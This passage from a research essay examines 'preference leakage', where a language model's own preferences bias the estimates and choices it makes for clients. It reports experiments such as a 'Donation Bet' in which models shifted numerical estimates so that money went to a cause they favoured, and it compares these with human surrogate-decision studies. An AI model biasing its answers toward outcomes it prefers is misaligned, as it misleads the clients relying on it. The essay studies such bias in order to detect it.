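| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Even at the top of its interval, the effect of a preferred outcome was only about 13 per cent as large as the effect of the plea to try hard. The effect was no larger for pairs of outcomes that were further apart in the model's ranking, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not change it.

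Harmful outcomes did make the work worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before judging. They had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the lower quality may be a milder form of refusal. This effect apparently does not extend to every outcome a model ranks low, since it did not appear for the less preferred outcomes, which came from the bottom thirds of the rankings and included policies such as a nationwide ban on abortion.

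### Why judgement calls may be different

Differences between the models can't fully explain why preferences affect estimates more than performance. The same model, Kimi K2.5, was biased in the Donation Bet, but a preferred outcome did not reliably improve its work in the writing competition.

The model's action affects the outcome much more directly in the bet than in the competition. In the bet, the model can identify the numbers that send money to the good cause and only has to give one of them. In the competition, it can't choose to win. It would have to treat the outcome as a reason to write better, without information about the other entries. A plea to try hard removes that step because it is a direct request for better work.

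The tasks also differ in how much judgement they allow. With 117,000 giraffes, 250 spots each gives about 29 million spots in total, and 300 each gives about 35 million. Both estimates are defensible, so when the threshold is 30 million, a model can secure the good donation without giving an obviously wrong answer. A BoolQ passage usually determines the answer, so a model could favour one entity over another only by getting some questions wrong. The payment experiment fits this explanation because there is no correct number of retries.

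Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a task is framed as helping a user. This might explain the BoolQ results, where the models were already close to their normal accuracy. It explains the writing results less well, because the models wrote better after the plea and so had been holding back some quality. If the preferences are only learned associations, as the researchers suspect, they could easily influence a forecast about a named company without making a model work harder. Learned associations explain the Donation Bet less naturally, because the model has to work out which side of the threshold benefits the good cause and sometimes revises its estimate several times to reach that side.

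An experimenter could test the role of judgement by gradually removing it from the bet. If the prompt gave the number of giraffes and the number of spots on each, only multiplication would remain, and the bias should almost disappear. In the reverse test, the models from the writing competition would judge two essays of similar quality, and their choice would determine whether an outcome they prefer occurs. If the outcome affected their verdicts, the preferences that failed to improve their writing would have biased their judgement.

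## People who choose for others

People often have to choose for someone else, as when a daughter consents to surgery for her unconscious father or an adviser picks a client's investments. Psychologists call the person choosing a *surrogate* and have long suspected surrogates of *projection*, using their own preferences to predict someone else's. Their studies compare what people want for themselves with what they predict or choose for others, much as a study of leakage compares free and delegated choices.

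### Predicting what a partner would want

Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, asked 22 couples, together for 32 years on average, to value ten health benefits and ten lifestyle items. For each health benefit, participants said how many extra years of life they would want to give it up. For each lifestyle item, they named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Everyone answered once for themselves and once as they thought their partner would. The researchers then repeated the study with 186 students paired at random, about a third of whom knew their partner.

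They calculated each person's correlations across the ten items of each kind, then averaged them:

| Correlation between | Couples, health | Couples, lifestyle | Students, health | Students, lifestyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own values and predictions | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Predictions and partner's actual values | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Predictions and partner's actual values, adjusted for own values | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

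The partial correlations in the last row are all above zero, so people knew something about their partners that they could not have learned from their own tastes. Among the students, though, very little accuracy remained for lifestyle items.

The first row is weaker evidence of projection than it looks, because if both partners value the same items highly, even someone who predicted their partner perfectly would show a correlation with their own values. A correlation adjusted for the partner's actual values would be more useful, but Tunney and Ziegler don't report one. Treating their averages as if they came from one person gives an adjusted correlation of roughly 0.3 for health and 0.4 for lifestyle among the couples. Some projection seems likely, although the partners' answers are noisy and the adjustment is incomplete.

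Students who knew each other predicted each other's lifestyle values more accurately than strangers did (0.37 versus 0.19), but their predictions were also closer to their own values (0.61 versus 0.42). Students who know each other may be more alike, in which case projecting their own values onto each other can be a sensible way to guess.

### Choosing treatment for a partner

People who decide for others don't always choose what they think the other person would want. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) reviews earlier research on relatives who decide for patients. In that research, relatives predicted patients' treatment wishes correctly about 68 per cent of the time, and their decisions often leaned towards what they would want themselves.

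In one study, 12 couples aged 59 to 81 imagined a fatal illness and a treatment whose chance of success ranged from 90 to 10 per cent. Depending on the scenario, a failed treatment would leave the patient dead, bedbound or unaware. Participants said which chances they would accept for themselves and for their partner. On average, the lowest chance they accepted for their partner was about 9 percentage points below the lowest they accepted for themselves. This figure excludes one couple with unusual health preferences.

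Projection can't explain the difference, because every participant was both a surrogate and a patient. The average choice for a partner would have equalled the average choice for oneself if everyone had followed their own wishes, followed their partner's wishes correctly, or mixed the two in the same proportion. In interviews, participants said they meant to respect their partner's wishes but also wanted to give their partner a better chance of living.

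People can have preferences about what happens to others that their choices for themselves don't reveal. A model might also choose more cautiously for a client than it does when it has no client. Its errors when choosing for the client could then lean away from the choices it makes freely, and a researcher who looked only for errors that lean towards those choices would miss the preference.

### Taking risks for others

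Whether people are more cautious when choosing for others depends on the type of decision. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. People took 0.55 standard deviations more risk for others in decisions about relationships and 0.27 less in medical decisions. In financial decisions, they took the same risk on average, but less for others when choosing between losses.

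Opposite shifts in different people can also average out to zero. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2017), 99 participants chose between sure sums and chances of winning £100. Most were cautious with their own money and less cautious with a stranger's. The ten who took unusually large risks for themselves were more careful for the stranger. That could be partly regression to the mean, because the researchers identified the ten from the same noisy choices they then compared with choices for others.

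The results also depend on whether the choice costs the surrogate anything. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) had 267 people choose between money for themselves and money or lotteries for a stranger, and compared this with the usual method, in which choosing for a stranger is free. About 20 per cent almost always kept the money in the questions about risk. Such people can't be identified when choosing is free, and the researchers left them out of their main estimates.

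They assumed that *x* dollars are worth *x*^θ, where a lower θ means a stronger dislike of risk. A 50 per cent chance of $20 is then worth as much as a sure 20 × 0.5^(1/θ) dollars. With the costly method, θ was 0.62 for the chooser's own money and 0.55 for the stranger's, so choosers valued this lottery at about $6.50 for themselves and $5.70 for the stranger. With the free method, the estimates were 0.63 and 0.67, which suggests that choosers were less cautious for the stranger, although the difference could be due to chance.

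The estimates from costly choices may partly measure generosity. The fitted utility functions have no separate term for how much the chooser cares about the stranger's money, and a lower θ reduces the value placed on that money (15^0.55 is 17 per cent less than 15^0.62). Someone who merely cared less about the stranger would therefore also get a lower θ. A simpler comparison, between a sure sum for the stranger and a lottery for the stranger, avoids this problem and also finds that people are more cautious for strangers than for themselves. It does not confirm another of the estimates, that people are less patient for strangers than for themselves.

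Agranov and colleagues report that people's attitudes to their own risks did not predict their attitudes to the stranger's. That would be evidence against projection, but the study's design suggests a different interpretation. The researchers first found a sure sum and a lottery that each participant liked equally for herself, then multiplied the amounts by 1.5 and asked her to value both options for the stranger. A participant who was indifferent between $9 and a 50 per cent chance of $18.50 would value $13.50 and a 50 per cent chance of $27.75. A more cautious one, indifferent between $5 and a 50 per cent chance of $20.50, would value $7.50 and a 50 per cent chance of $30.75.

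If the second participant's caution applied only to her own money, she should usually value the stranger's lottery well above the sure $7.50. But the gap between the two valuations was nearly the same however cautious people were with their own money. We would expect this if they applied their own attitudes to the stranger, or if they paid little attention to the amounts.

### When the surrogate knows the client's choice

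The human experiment closest to a delegated task is *Do as I Do* (Buckle and Luhan, 2023). Its 200 participants each had £2.25 and decided how much to invest. The investment had a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of earning a profit of 2.5 times the stake. Participants then decided how much to invest for a client, who was another participant, making one decision for each of the ten amounts the client might have invested for themselves. They earned nothing from these decisions, and the researchers did not tell them to follow the client's choice.

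As the client's own investment rose from nothing to £2.25, the average amount people invested for the client rose only from £0.89 to £1.26. The formula for the pull target gives about £1.05, which is close to both the average people invested for themselves (£1.12) and the middle of the range (£1.125). The averages alone therefore can't distinguish projection from careless answers.

Differences between people are more informative. In Buckle and Luhan's regression, the chooser's own investment had a coefficient of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the client's. Random answers would not produce the 0.60, but a wish to be consistent might contribute to it, since everyone invested for themselves first.

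Buckle and Luhan also paid choosers for correctly guessing whether the client would earn more from the chooser's investment or from the client's own. Among the 95 who guessed the chooser's, the coefficient on the chooser's own investment rose to 0.81. Some of the apparent projection may therefore come from choosers believing that their own investment would earn the client more. That belief was correct on average for those who had invested more than the client, because each extra pound invested earned an expected profit of about 17p.

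Other experiments also find that people have reasons for imposing their own choices. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) found in *What Motivates Paternalism?* that people often removed impatient options from others' menus, in line with their own ideals, and believed they were helping. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), people who knew what someone else preferred still gave their own preference similar weight. But they were also more likely to impose an option because it was riskless. Riskless options tended to be the ones they preferred, so a simple correlation between their preferences and the options they imposed would have overstated the influence of those preferences.

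### Financial advisers and their own portfolios

Financial advisers choose investments both for themselves and for their clients. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses trading records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering more than 4,000 advisers, almost 500,000 clients and most of the advisers' own accounts. Critics often blame costly advice on commissions, which can reward advisers for selling expensive funds. If commissions were the whole explanation, advisers should avoid such funds when they invest for themselves.

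The funds in advisers' own portfolios charged slightly more than those in their clients' portfolios, averaging 2.44 per cent a year compared with 2.35 per cent. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than comparable passive investments. Advisers who chased recent winners or traded often tended to have clients who did the same, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.31 depending on the habit.

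These correlations could arise if clients sought out advisers who shared their tastes. The researchers therefore studied clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry, most of whom moved to a new adviser as a group. In the 2018 working paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues report that about 1 per cent of a client's purchases coincided with those of the future adviser before the move, and more than four times that share did afterwards. This resembles the cross-model control, since the client stays the same and only the chooser changes. A companion study by Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), *Retail Financial Advice*, found that advisers gave similar portfolios to clients with different attitudes to risk.

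Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely but wrongly believed in active management, in which a fund's managers try to beat the market. Advisers who left the industry no longer had clients to persuade, but they went on buying funds that were just as expensive for their type. Advisers also invested most like their clients when their own portfolios were relatively large, which is when holding expensive funds only to persuade clients would have cost them most. The average adviser would have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying the clients' portfolios exactly. Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest for other advisers.

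This is good evidence that the advisers were sincere, but it doesn't establish that their beliefs caused their choices. An adviser who enjoys picking winners, or finds index funds dull, might also buy active funds before, during and after an advisory career and recommend them to clients. The researchers infer beliefs from advisers' purchases, which could also reflect tastes.

### Separating a mistaken belief from a taste

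The same ambiguity can arise with language models. Suppose a client wants the highest expected return, and the expected return is 6 per cent for an index fund and 5 per cent for an active fund. Model A wrongly forecasts 7 per cent for the active fund and has no other reason to choose it. Model B forecasts both returns correctly but has a preference for active funds equivalent to an extra 1.5 percentage points of return, and it gives this preference full weight when choosing for clients.

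Both models choose the active fund for themselves and for the client. Each model's choice for itself predicts its error for the client equally well, but only B's error is preference leakage, where the model's own preference influences what it chooses for someone else. Comparing more models won't necessarily help identify leakage, because models can differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes.

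This problem doesn't arise with the client who gave the model a formula for museums and restaurants, because the model has no returns to forecast. The same faulty method of calculation could still affect both choices. Beliefs matter whenever the best choice depends on facts the model has to estimate, as it usually does in real advice.

The most direct check is to ask the model for its forecasts in separate conversations, where no client or choice depends on them. The researcher can then work out which choice is best according to those forecasts. A's choice is correct by its own forecasts, while B's is not. Yamin and colleagues used a similar separation when they asked models for the probability of illness.

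Preferences can also bias forecasts. The donation bets showed that models may shift an estimate to get an outcome they favour, so the forecasting question should not reveal what is at stake. Estimates of what a client wants need the same care. In *Stereotypes and false consensus*, Roth and Voskort (2014) had financial professionals and students predict other people's attitudes to risk. The participants relied partly on their own attitudes, even though they could see how those people had rated themselves.

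The researcher can also correct the belief. If the prompt gives the true returns, A should switch to the index fund for itself and for the client, while B should stay with the active fund. The researcher can then measure B's taste by raising the index fund's return, since B will switch once the index fund leads by more than 1.5 points. The new figures may not change the model's forecast, so the researcher should ask for it again after supplying them. Invented funds would be less likely to conflict with what the model already believes.

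Some evidence suggests that knowledge changes people's choices in this way. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a study by Bronnenberg and colleagues in which pharmacists and chefs were less likely than other shoppers to buy national brands when cheaper store brands were available. They may differ from other shoppers in ways besides knowledge, but an experimenter can give a model information in some prompts and withhold it in others.

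The researcher can also reverse the client's objective. Suppose another client is playing a game in which the fund with the lower return wins. A will now choose the index fund, because it expects the active fund to do better. B will choose the active fund, which it likes and which is also the correct answer.

| Task | Model A, mistaken forecast | Model B, taste for active funds |
|---|---|---|
| Client wants the higher return | Active (wrong) | Active (wrong) |
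| Same client, with the true returns supplied | Index (right) | Active (wrong) |
| Client wants the lower return | Index (wrong) | Active (right) |

A mistaken belief therefore leads to errors in opposite directions for the two clients, whereas a taste always favours the same fund. If a real model has both, the researcher would have to vary the returns and estimate the two effects together.

The distinction also affects how to fix the errors. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that banning commissions would not improve the advice of financial advisers who already invest their own money the same way. Similarly, telling a model to set aside its own preferences would not correct a false forecast.

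In *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), 190 professional advisers each recommended one of seven portfolios, numbered from safest to riskiest, to each of ten fictional clients. ChatGPT and Gemini then made recommendations for the same clients. The human advisers' recommendations averaged 3.68. When the prompt included no details about a human adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower.

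The models may have favoured safe investments, underestimated the returns from shares, or overestimated how much the clients disliked risk. Baeckström and Matkovskyy did not measure what the models would choose without a client. They found that when the prompt described a human adviser, Gemini's recommendations followed that adviser's own portfolio, especially for the riskiest portfolios, but this could be a response to the prompt rather than Gemini's own preference. A follow-up could ask each model, in separate conversations, to choose a portfolio without a client, forecast the returns, and estimate each client's tolerance for risk.

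## Guesses about what a typical user wants

When a model doesn't know exactly what a client wants, it has to guess, and it can sensibly guess that she wants what most people in her position want. This expectation is the model's *typical-user prior*. It complicates the search for leakage because the prior and the model's free choices may come from the same training text. If most writing about Lisbon recommends the museums, a model may expect visitors to want museums, and may also choose museums when it has no client. Its errors for restaurant lovers will then lean towards its free choices, even though it based those errors only on a guess about what the clients wanted.

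Even an assistant with no tastes would make such errors. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) describe such an assistant mathematically in *When to Ask a Question*. Its users belong to two groups, such as visitors who prefer museums and visitors who prefer restaurants, though each user differs from their group's usual preference on some items. The assistant knows how common each group is, but not which group a particular user belongs to.

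Suppose 70 per cent of visitors are in the museum group, and visitors differ from their group on one item in ten. An assistant that asks no questions should plan for the museum group every time. It will match 90 per cent of a museum-group visitor's preferences, but only 10 per cent of a restaurant-group visitor's. Someone who saw only the plans might conclude that the assistant liked museums. If it asks each visitor about one item and infers the group from the answer, it will match 82 per cent of the remaining preferences in both groups.

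### When projection makes sense

A chooser's own taste can also be evidence of what other people want. In the *false consensus effect*, people who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Psychologists treated this effect as an error for years. As Krueger and Clement explain in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994), the psychologist Robyn Dawes challenged this view in 1989 by pointing out that a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population.

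If every percentage is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen *k* people out of *n* make a choice should estimate that the share of the population who would make it is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

A woman who knows only that she enjoys Ingmar Bergman's films should therefore estimate that two thirds of people do. Her fiancé, who knows only that he doesn't, should estimate one third. Both have reasoned correctly, even though they disagree. Dawes (1999) later remarked that psychologists call this inference "false consensus" only when the single observation is about oneself.

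The same reasoning applies to budgets. Suppose a travel agent believes that visitors spend an average of €50 out of €100 on museums, but she is unsure of this average, with a standard deviation of 10. Individual visitors vary around the true average, also with a standard deviation of 10. She would spend €70 herself. Her best guess for a stranger is

50 + [10² / (10² + 10²)] × (70 − 50) = 60.

Half of the €20 gap counts as evidence that the average is higher than she thought, and the other half as her own unusual taste. A colleague who would spend €30 should guess €40 for the same stranger. A researcher comparing the two agents would find that their own tastes perfectly predicted their guesses, although neither was trying to impose those tastes.

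Projection should shrink as the chooser learns about other people. If the agent had also seen 20 randomly chosen visitors spend an average of €50, she would give her own taste a weight of only 1/22, and her best guess would be about €50.90. Language models are trained on text about far more than 20 visitors, so a model that used this information well would project little.

A model also isn't one of the visitors. Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* shows that if everyone's traits come from the same unknown distribution, a rational person's beliefs about others will correlate with their own behaviour. A model's tastes meet this condition only as far as training has made them resemble human tastes.

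Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested whether people project their own attitudes onto others too much. His subjects predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate-school peer or their spouse. Overall, 65 per cent would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. But 63 per cent of those predicting consumers projected too much, as did 16 per cent of those predicting peers and 24 per cent of those predicting spouses.

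### More projection than the evidence justifies

Krueger and Clement tested whether people project more than Dawes's argument justifies. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements about themselves, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of adults would agree. They then correlated each student's own answers with the errors in that student's estimates. If students had given their own answers only as much weight as was justified, this correlation should have been about zero. It averaged 0.16, and neither a warning about the bias nor feedback on the true percentages reduced it.

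Projection still helped these students. Their estimates correlated only 0.07 with the true percentages, and the correlation fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers.

Another of their experiments gave students much better evidence than their own choice. The students read about an experimenter who had asked people to walk around a campus wearing a sandwich board, and they estimated how many had agreed. They then imagined meeting 20 randomly chosen participants, all of whom had agreed. With that evidence, a student's own willingness should have changed the estimate by only about 4.5 percentage points, but students who would have worn the board still gave estimates about 15 points higher than students who would have refused.

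Both groups also gave too little weight to the 20 participants. Their estimates averaged 67 and 52 per cent, whereas Dawes's rule gives about 95 per cent. Other students came closer, reaching 84 per cent, on an equivalent problem about coloured chips in an urn, where they had no choice of their own to project.

Excessive projection fits the definition of preference leakage, since a chooser with different tastes would have made different errors. But if a model favours museums only because it predicts that most visitors want them, changing its own taste would not change its errors for clients, so a typical-user prior does not fit the definition.

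### False consensus in language models

Few researchers have tested directly for false consensus in language models. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) used four stories from the original human research, in which a character must choose between two options. In one, a student can write a term paper alone or in a group. When free to choose, the models nearly always picked the same option, so there were too few opposite choices to compare. The researchers therefore told each model that it had chosen one option or the other and asked how many people would agree.

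When Claude 3 Opus had supposedly chosen to work alone, it estimated that 60 per cent of people would prefer to work alone, compared with 40 per cent when it had supposedly chosen the group. The human figures were 67 and 46 per cent. GPT-4 answered about 60 per cent in both cases. Each of the four models showed a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories, although some of the gaps were only 1 to 3 points.

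A 20-point gap doesn't establish a bias, because Dawes's rule allows a gap of 33 points for someone with no other information. The models had other information, so their gap should have been smaller than 33 points, but nobody knows by how much. The assigned choices also make the result harder to interpret, because a model may treat "you chose to work alone" as a fact about the student it is playing. The test would then measure how the model generalises from one person's choice. Choi and colleagues report that the effect also appeared where the models' free choices varied.

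Preferences trained into a model would allow a stronger test. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama to have different attitudes to risk. A researcher could ask each copy which portfolio a typical investor would pick. If the cautious copy predicted a safer portfolio than the other copy did, its own attitude would probably be affecting its prediction. The training might also have changed the copies' information about investors, so the researcher would need to check whether their answers to factual questions about investors had changed too.

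Conversely, what other people choose could influence what the model prefers. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that models misread human behaviour as evidence of what is good, and tests whether they favour a currency because people do, even when its objective value doesn't justify this. A model that acquired its preferences this way would make free choices that closely matched its forecasts of other people's choices, without projecting its own preferences onto them.

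### Why a complete utility should remove the guesswork

If a client states her utility in full, the model has nothing to guess, so it should give no weight to the average user's tastes or its own. *Beyond expert users* (2026) supports this with a test of five models as shopping assistants. When the models had the simulated user's full preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an average of 94.3 per cent. No model did as well when it had to learn the preferences through conversation.

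Guesswork can return if the model misreads the utility or doesn't fully trust it. Over a long task, it might lose track of the exponents, or it might suspect that a client who wrote 0.8 didn't mean it literally. Suppose the model expects a typical visitor to spend €60 on museums, with individual visitors varying by a standard deviation of 15. If its reading of the client's optimum has an error with a standard deviation of 5, the best weight for the typical visitor is

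5² / (5² + 15²) = 0.1.

On average, a client whose optimum is 80 gets 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78, and a client whose optimum is 20 gets 24. The pull target is then 60. If the model's free choice is also 60, these errors look exactly like a 10 per cent leak. Asking the model to restate the objective will show if it plainly misread the objective, but not if it doubted that the client meant what she wrote.

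Stated preferences can also be less complete than they look. A client who ranks a museum first, a concert second, a restaurant third and a boat trip fourth hasn't said whether she would rather have the museum and the boat trip or the concert and the restaurant. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, put questions like this to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight model from OpenAI. In almost every such pair, all four models favoured the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20.

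The models rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues let the models write code, the models built the same assumption into their programs. Giving them an option to say that there wasn't enough information helped on some tasks, but Claude also chose it when the stated preferences did settle the question.

Favouring the top item could reflect a belief about what people usually mean by a ranking, or it could be a shortcut. In either case, if a model used the same rule in its free choices, its errors for the client would match those choices. Knowing how much the client values each item would settle what she wants. If the four items are worth 10, 8, 7 and 1 to her, and these values can be added together, the concert and the restaurant are worth 15 and the museum and the boat trip only 11. A model that still picks the museum and the boat trip has made a measurable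 error.

### Drifting towards the default and the popular

When instructions are vague, a model's own opinions and its guesses about what a typical user wants both have more influence on its choices. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four models, all now old, vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. They found each model's default position by asking about every policy without mentioning a voter. They also included an opposite wording of each policy, so that a habit of answering yes would not be mistaken for an opinion.

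On contested policies, the models' predictions of how the voters would vote matched the models' own defaults 57 to 65 per cent of the time. In another version, Fulay and colleagues calculated the vote from the models' estimates of how well each outcome would serve the voter. When they gave most of the weight to the long term, agreement with the defaults rose to between 72 and 83 per cent. Average support for more immigration, which the models favoured by default, rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

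A guess about the typical voter's opinion can't easily explain this rise. The models predicted that voters would be fairly divided on immigration, so relying on that guess would have kept support near 59 per cent. The rise may instead reflect a prediction that more immigration would benefit most people in the long run. The models' defaults matched expert opinion on all the policies where experts largely agree, and the long-term estimates moved votes towards the defaults on those policies too. Because the voters were invented, nobody can check what would have been good for them, or even how they would have voted.

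Shopping and entertainment provide better evidence of a typical-user prior. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,000 Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed, so neither choice was clearly wrong. Without any information about the user, it leaned towards the more popular page, and its choices were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than random picks from the same pairs. The difference fell to 0.08 when it had a profile of the user.

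In a second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and AI agents picked the same number for them. An agent that knew nothing about the person chose items that were 2.2 standard deviations more popular than the person's own picks. An agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history chose items that were 0.74 standard deviations less popular than the person's own picks.

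If the agents had simply liked popular films, they should still have favored them somewhat once they had a profile. The reversal is more consistent with an agent that relies on averages when it knows nothing about the user and relies too heavily on a profile when it has one. The agents could still have a weak taste for popular films, since the larger effect of the profile would hide it.

Describing the client doesn't always displace the model's prior. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a GPT model simulated people's preferences between designs. Personas with demographic and personality details produced much the same preferences as personas with no features. A description can also bring in a different prior. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) warns that models' priors may include negative stereotypes, so a client described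 as a retired nurse might get a choice based on the model's assumptions about what retired nurses like.

### Asking for the forecast and choosing the clients

The simplest way to measure a typical-user prior is to ask the model, in separate conversations, to forecast how a typical client would divide the budget, using the same format as the free choices. The user-welfare ratings that Betley and colleagues collected can't replace these forecasts, because an activity can be good for visitors even if most of them don't want it.

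The study should concentrate on goods for which the forecast and the free choice differ. If they are the same for every pair of goods, no amount of data will separate them. Suitable items probably exist. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas. Where people were almost evenly split, repeated answers from the same model still usually agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. A model with such a one-sided answer might still correctly forecast that people would be divided. If it wrongly expected everyone to agree with it, the item would not help separate the two.

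Clients with unusual tastes help most when they share the model's unusual taste. Suppose the model's free choice is to spend 20 on museums, and it forecasts 60 for a typical visitor. With a 10 per cent pull, its choices would be:

| Client | Pull towards the model's own preference | Pull towards the typical visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the model's taste (optimum 20) | 20 (no error) | 24 (error +4) |
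| Has typical tastes (optimum 60) | 56 (error −4) | 60 (no error) |

A model that serves its own preference should make no errors for a client who shares that preference. If it spends too much on museums for that client, something else is causing the error. A tendency towards an even split would also cause an error there, so the study still needs the arithmetic control.

Other unusual clients may not help distinguish the two explanations. An optimum of 95, for example, is far from both the model's free choice and the typical visitor's optimum, so both explanations predict that the model will spend too little on museums.

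### Why adjusting for the forecast is not enough

A researcher who already has data might try to remove the effect of the typical-user prior statistically, by checking whether the model's free choices still predict its errors after adjusting for the forecasts. As with salience ratings, this works only if the measurements are accurate.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature correctly reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a statistically significant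 but spurious relationship 92 per cent of the time.

The same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose a model's errors come entirely from its typical-user prior. Its true forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with its errors and 0.7 with its free choices, so the correlation between free choices and errors is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Adjusting for the true forecasts would reduce this to zero, but adjusting for measured forecasts with a reliability of 0.5 would reduce it only to 0.27. With 100 pairs of goods, that would be statistically significant, and the researcher would wrongly report a preference.

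Better measurement reduces the problem, but more pairs of goods make it worse. With a reliability of 0.8, the adjusted correlation falls to 0.13, which could easily arise by chance in a study of 100 pairs. In a study of 400 pairs it would be significant, because the larger study estimates the same wrong number more precisely. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives are usually most common when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. When reliability is very low, even the spurious relationship is too weak to detect.

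They recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error in the analysis. In the example, a researcher who knew the reliability was 0.5 could correct the correlations for it, and the apparent preference would disappear. If the reliability is unknown, they suggest repeating the analysis with a range of values. Here, the adjusted correlation would be 0.17 at a reliability of 0.7 and zero at 0.5, so a researcher who couldn't rule out 0.5 would have no good evidence of leakage.

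Like Spearman's correction, this approach deals only with random noise. The language model might always forecast €60 for "a typical tourist" but choose as if people who let an AI plan their holiday were different. The bias would then remain.

Researchers can vary the prior instead of measuring it. Some prompts could say that the agency's clients spend an average of €30 on museums, and others that they spend €80, while each client's own utility stays the same and is stated in full. Errors that come from a typical-user prior should move with the stated average, whereas errors that come from the model's own preference should still lean towards its free choice. A number in the prompt may pull the model's answer towards it whatever it refers to, so researchers should also use the same numbers for something irrelevant, such as the number of rooms in the client's hotel. If changing the number of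 rooms moves the errors just as much, the model is probably not reasoning about typical clients.
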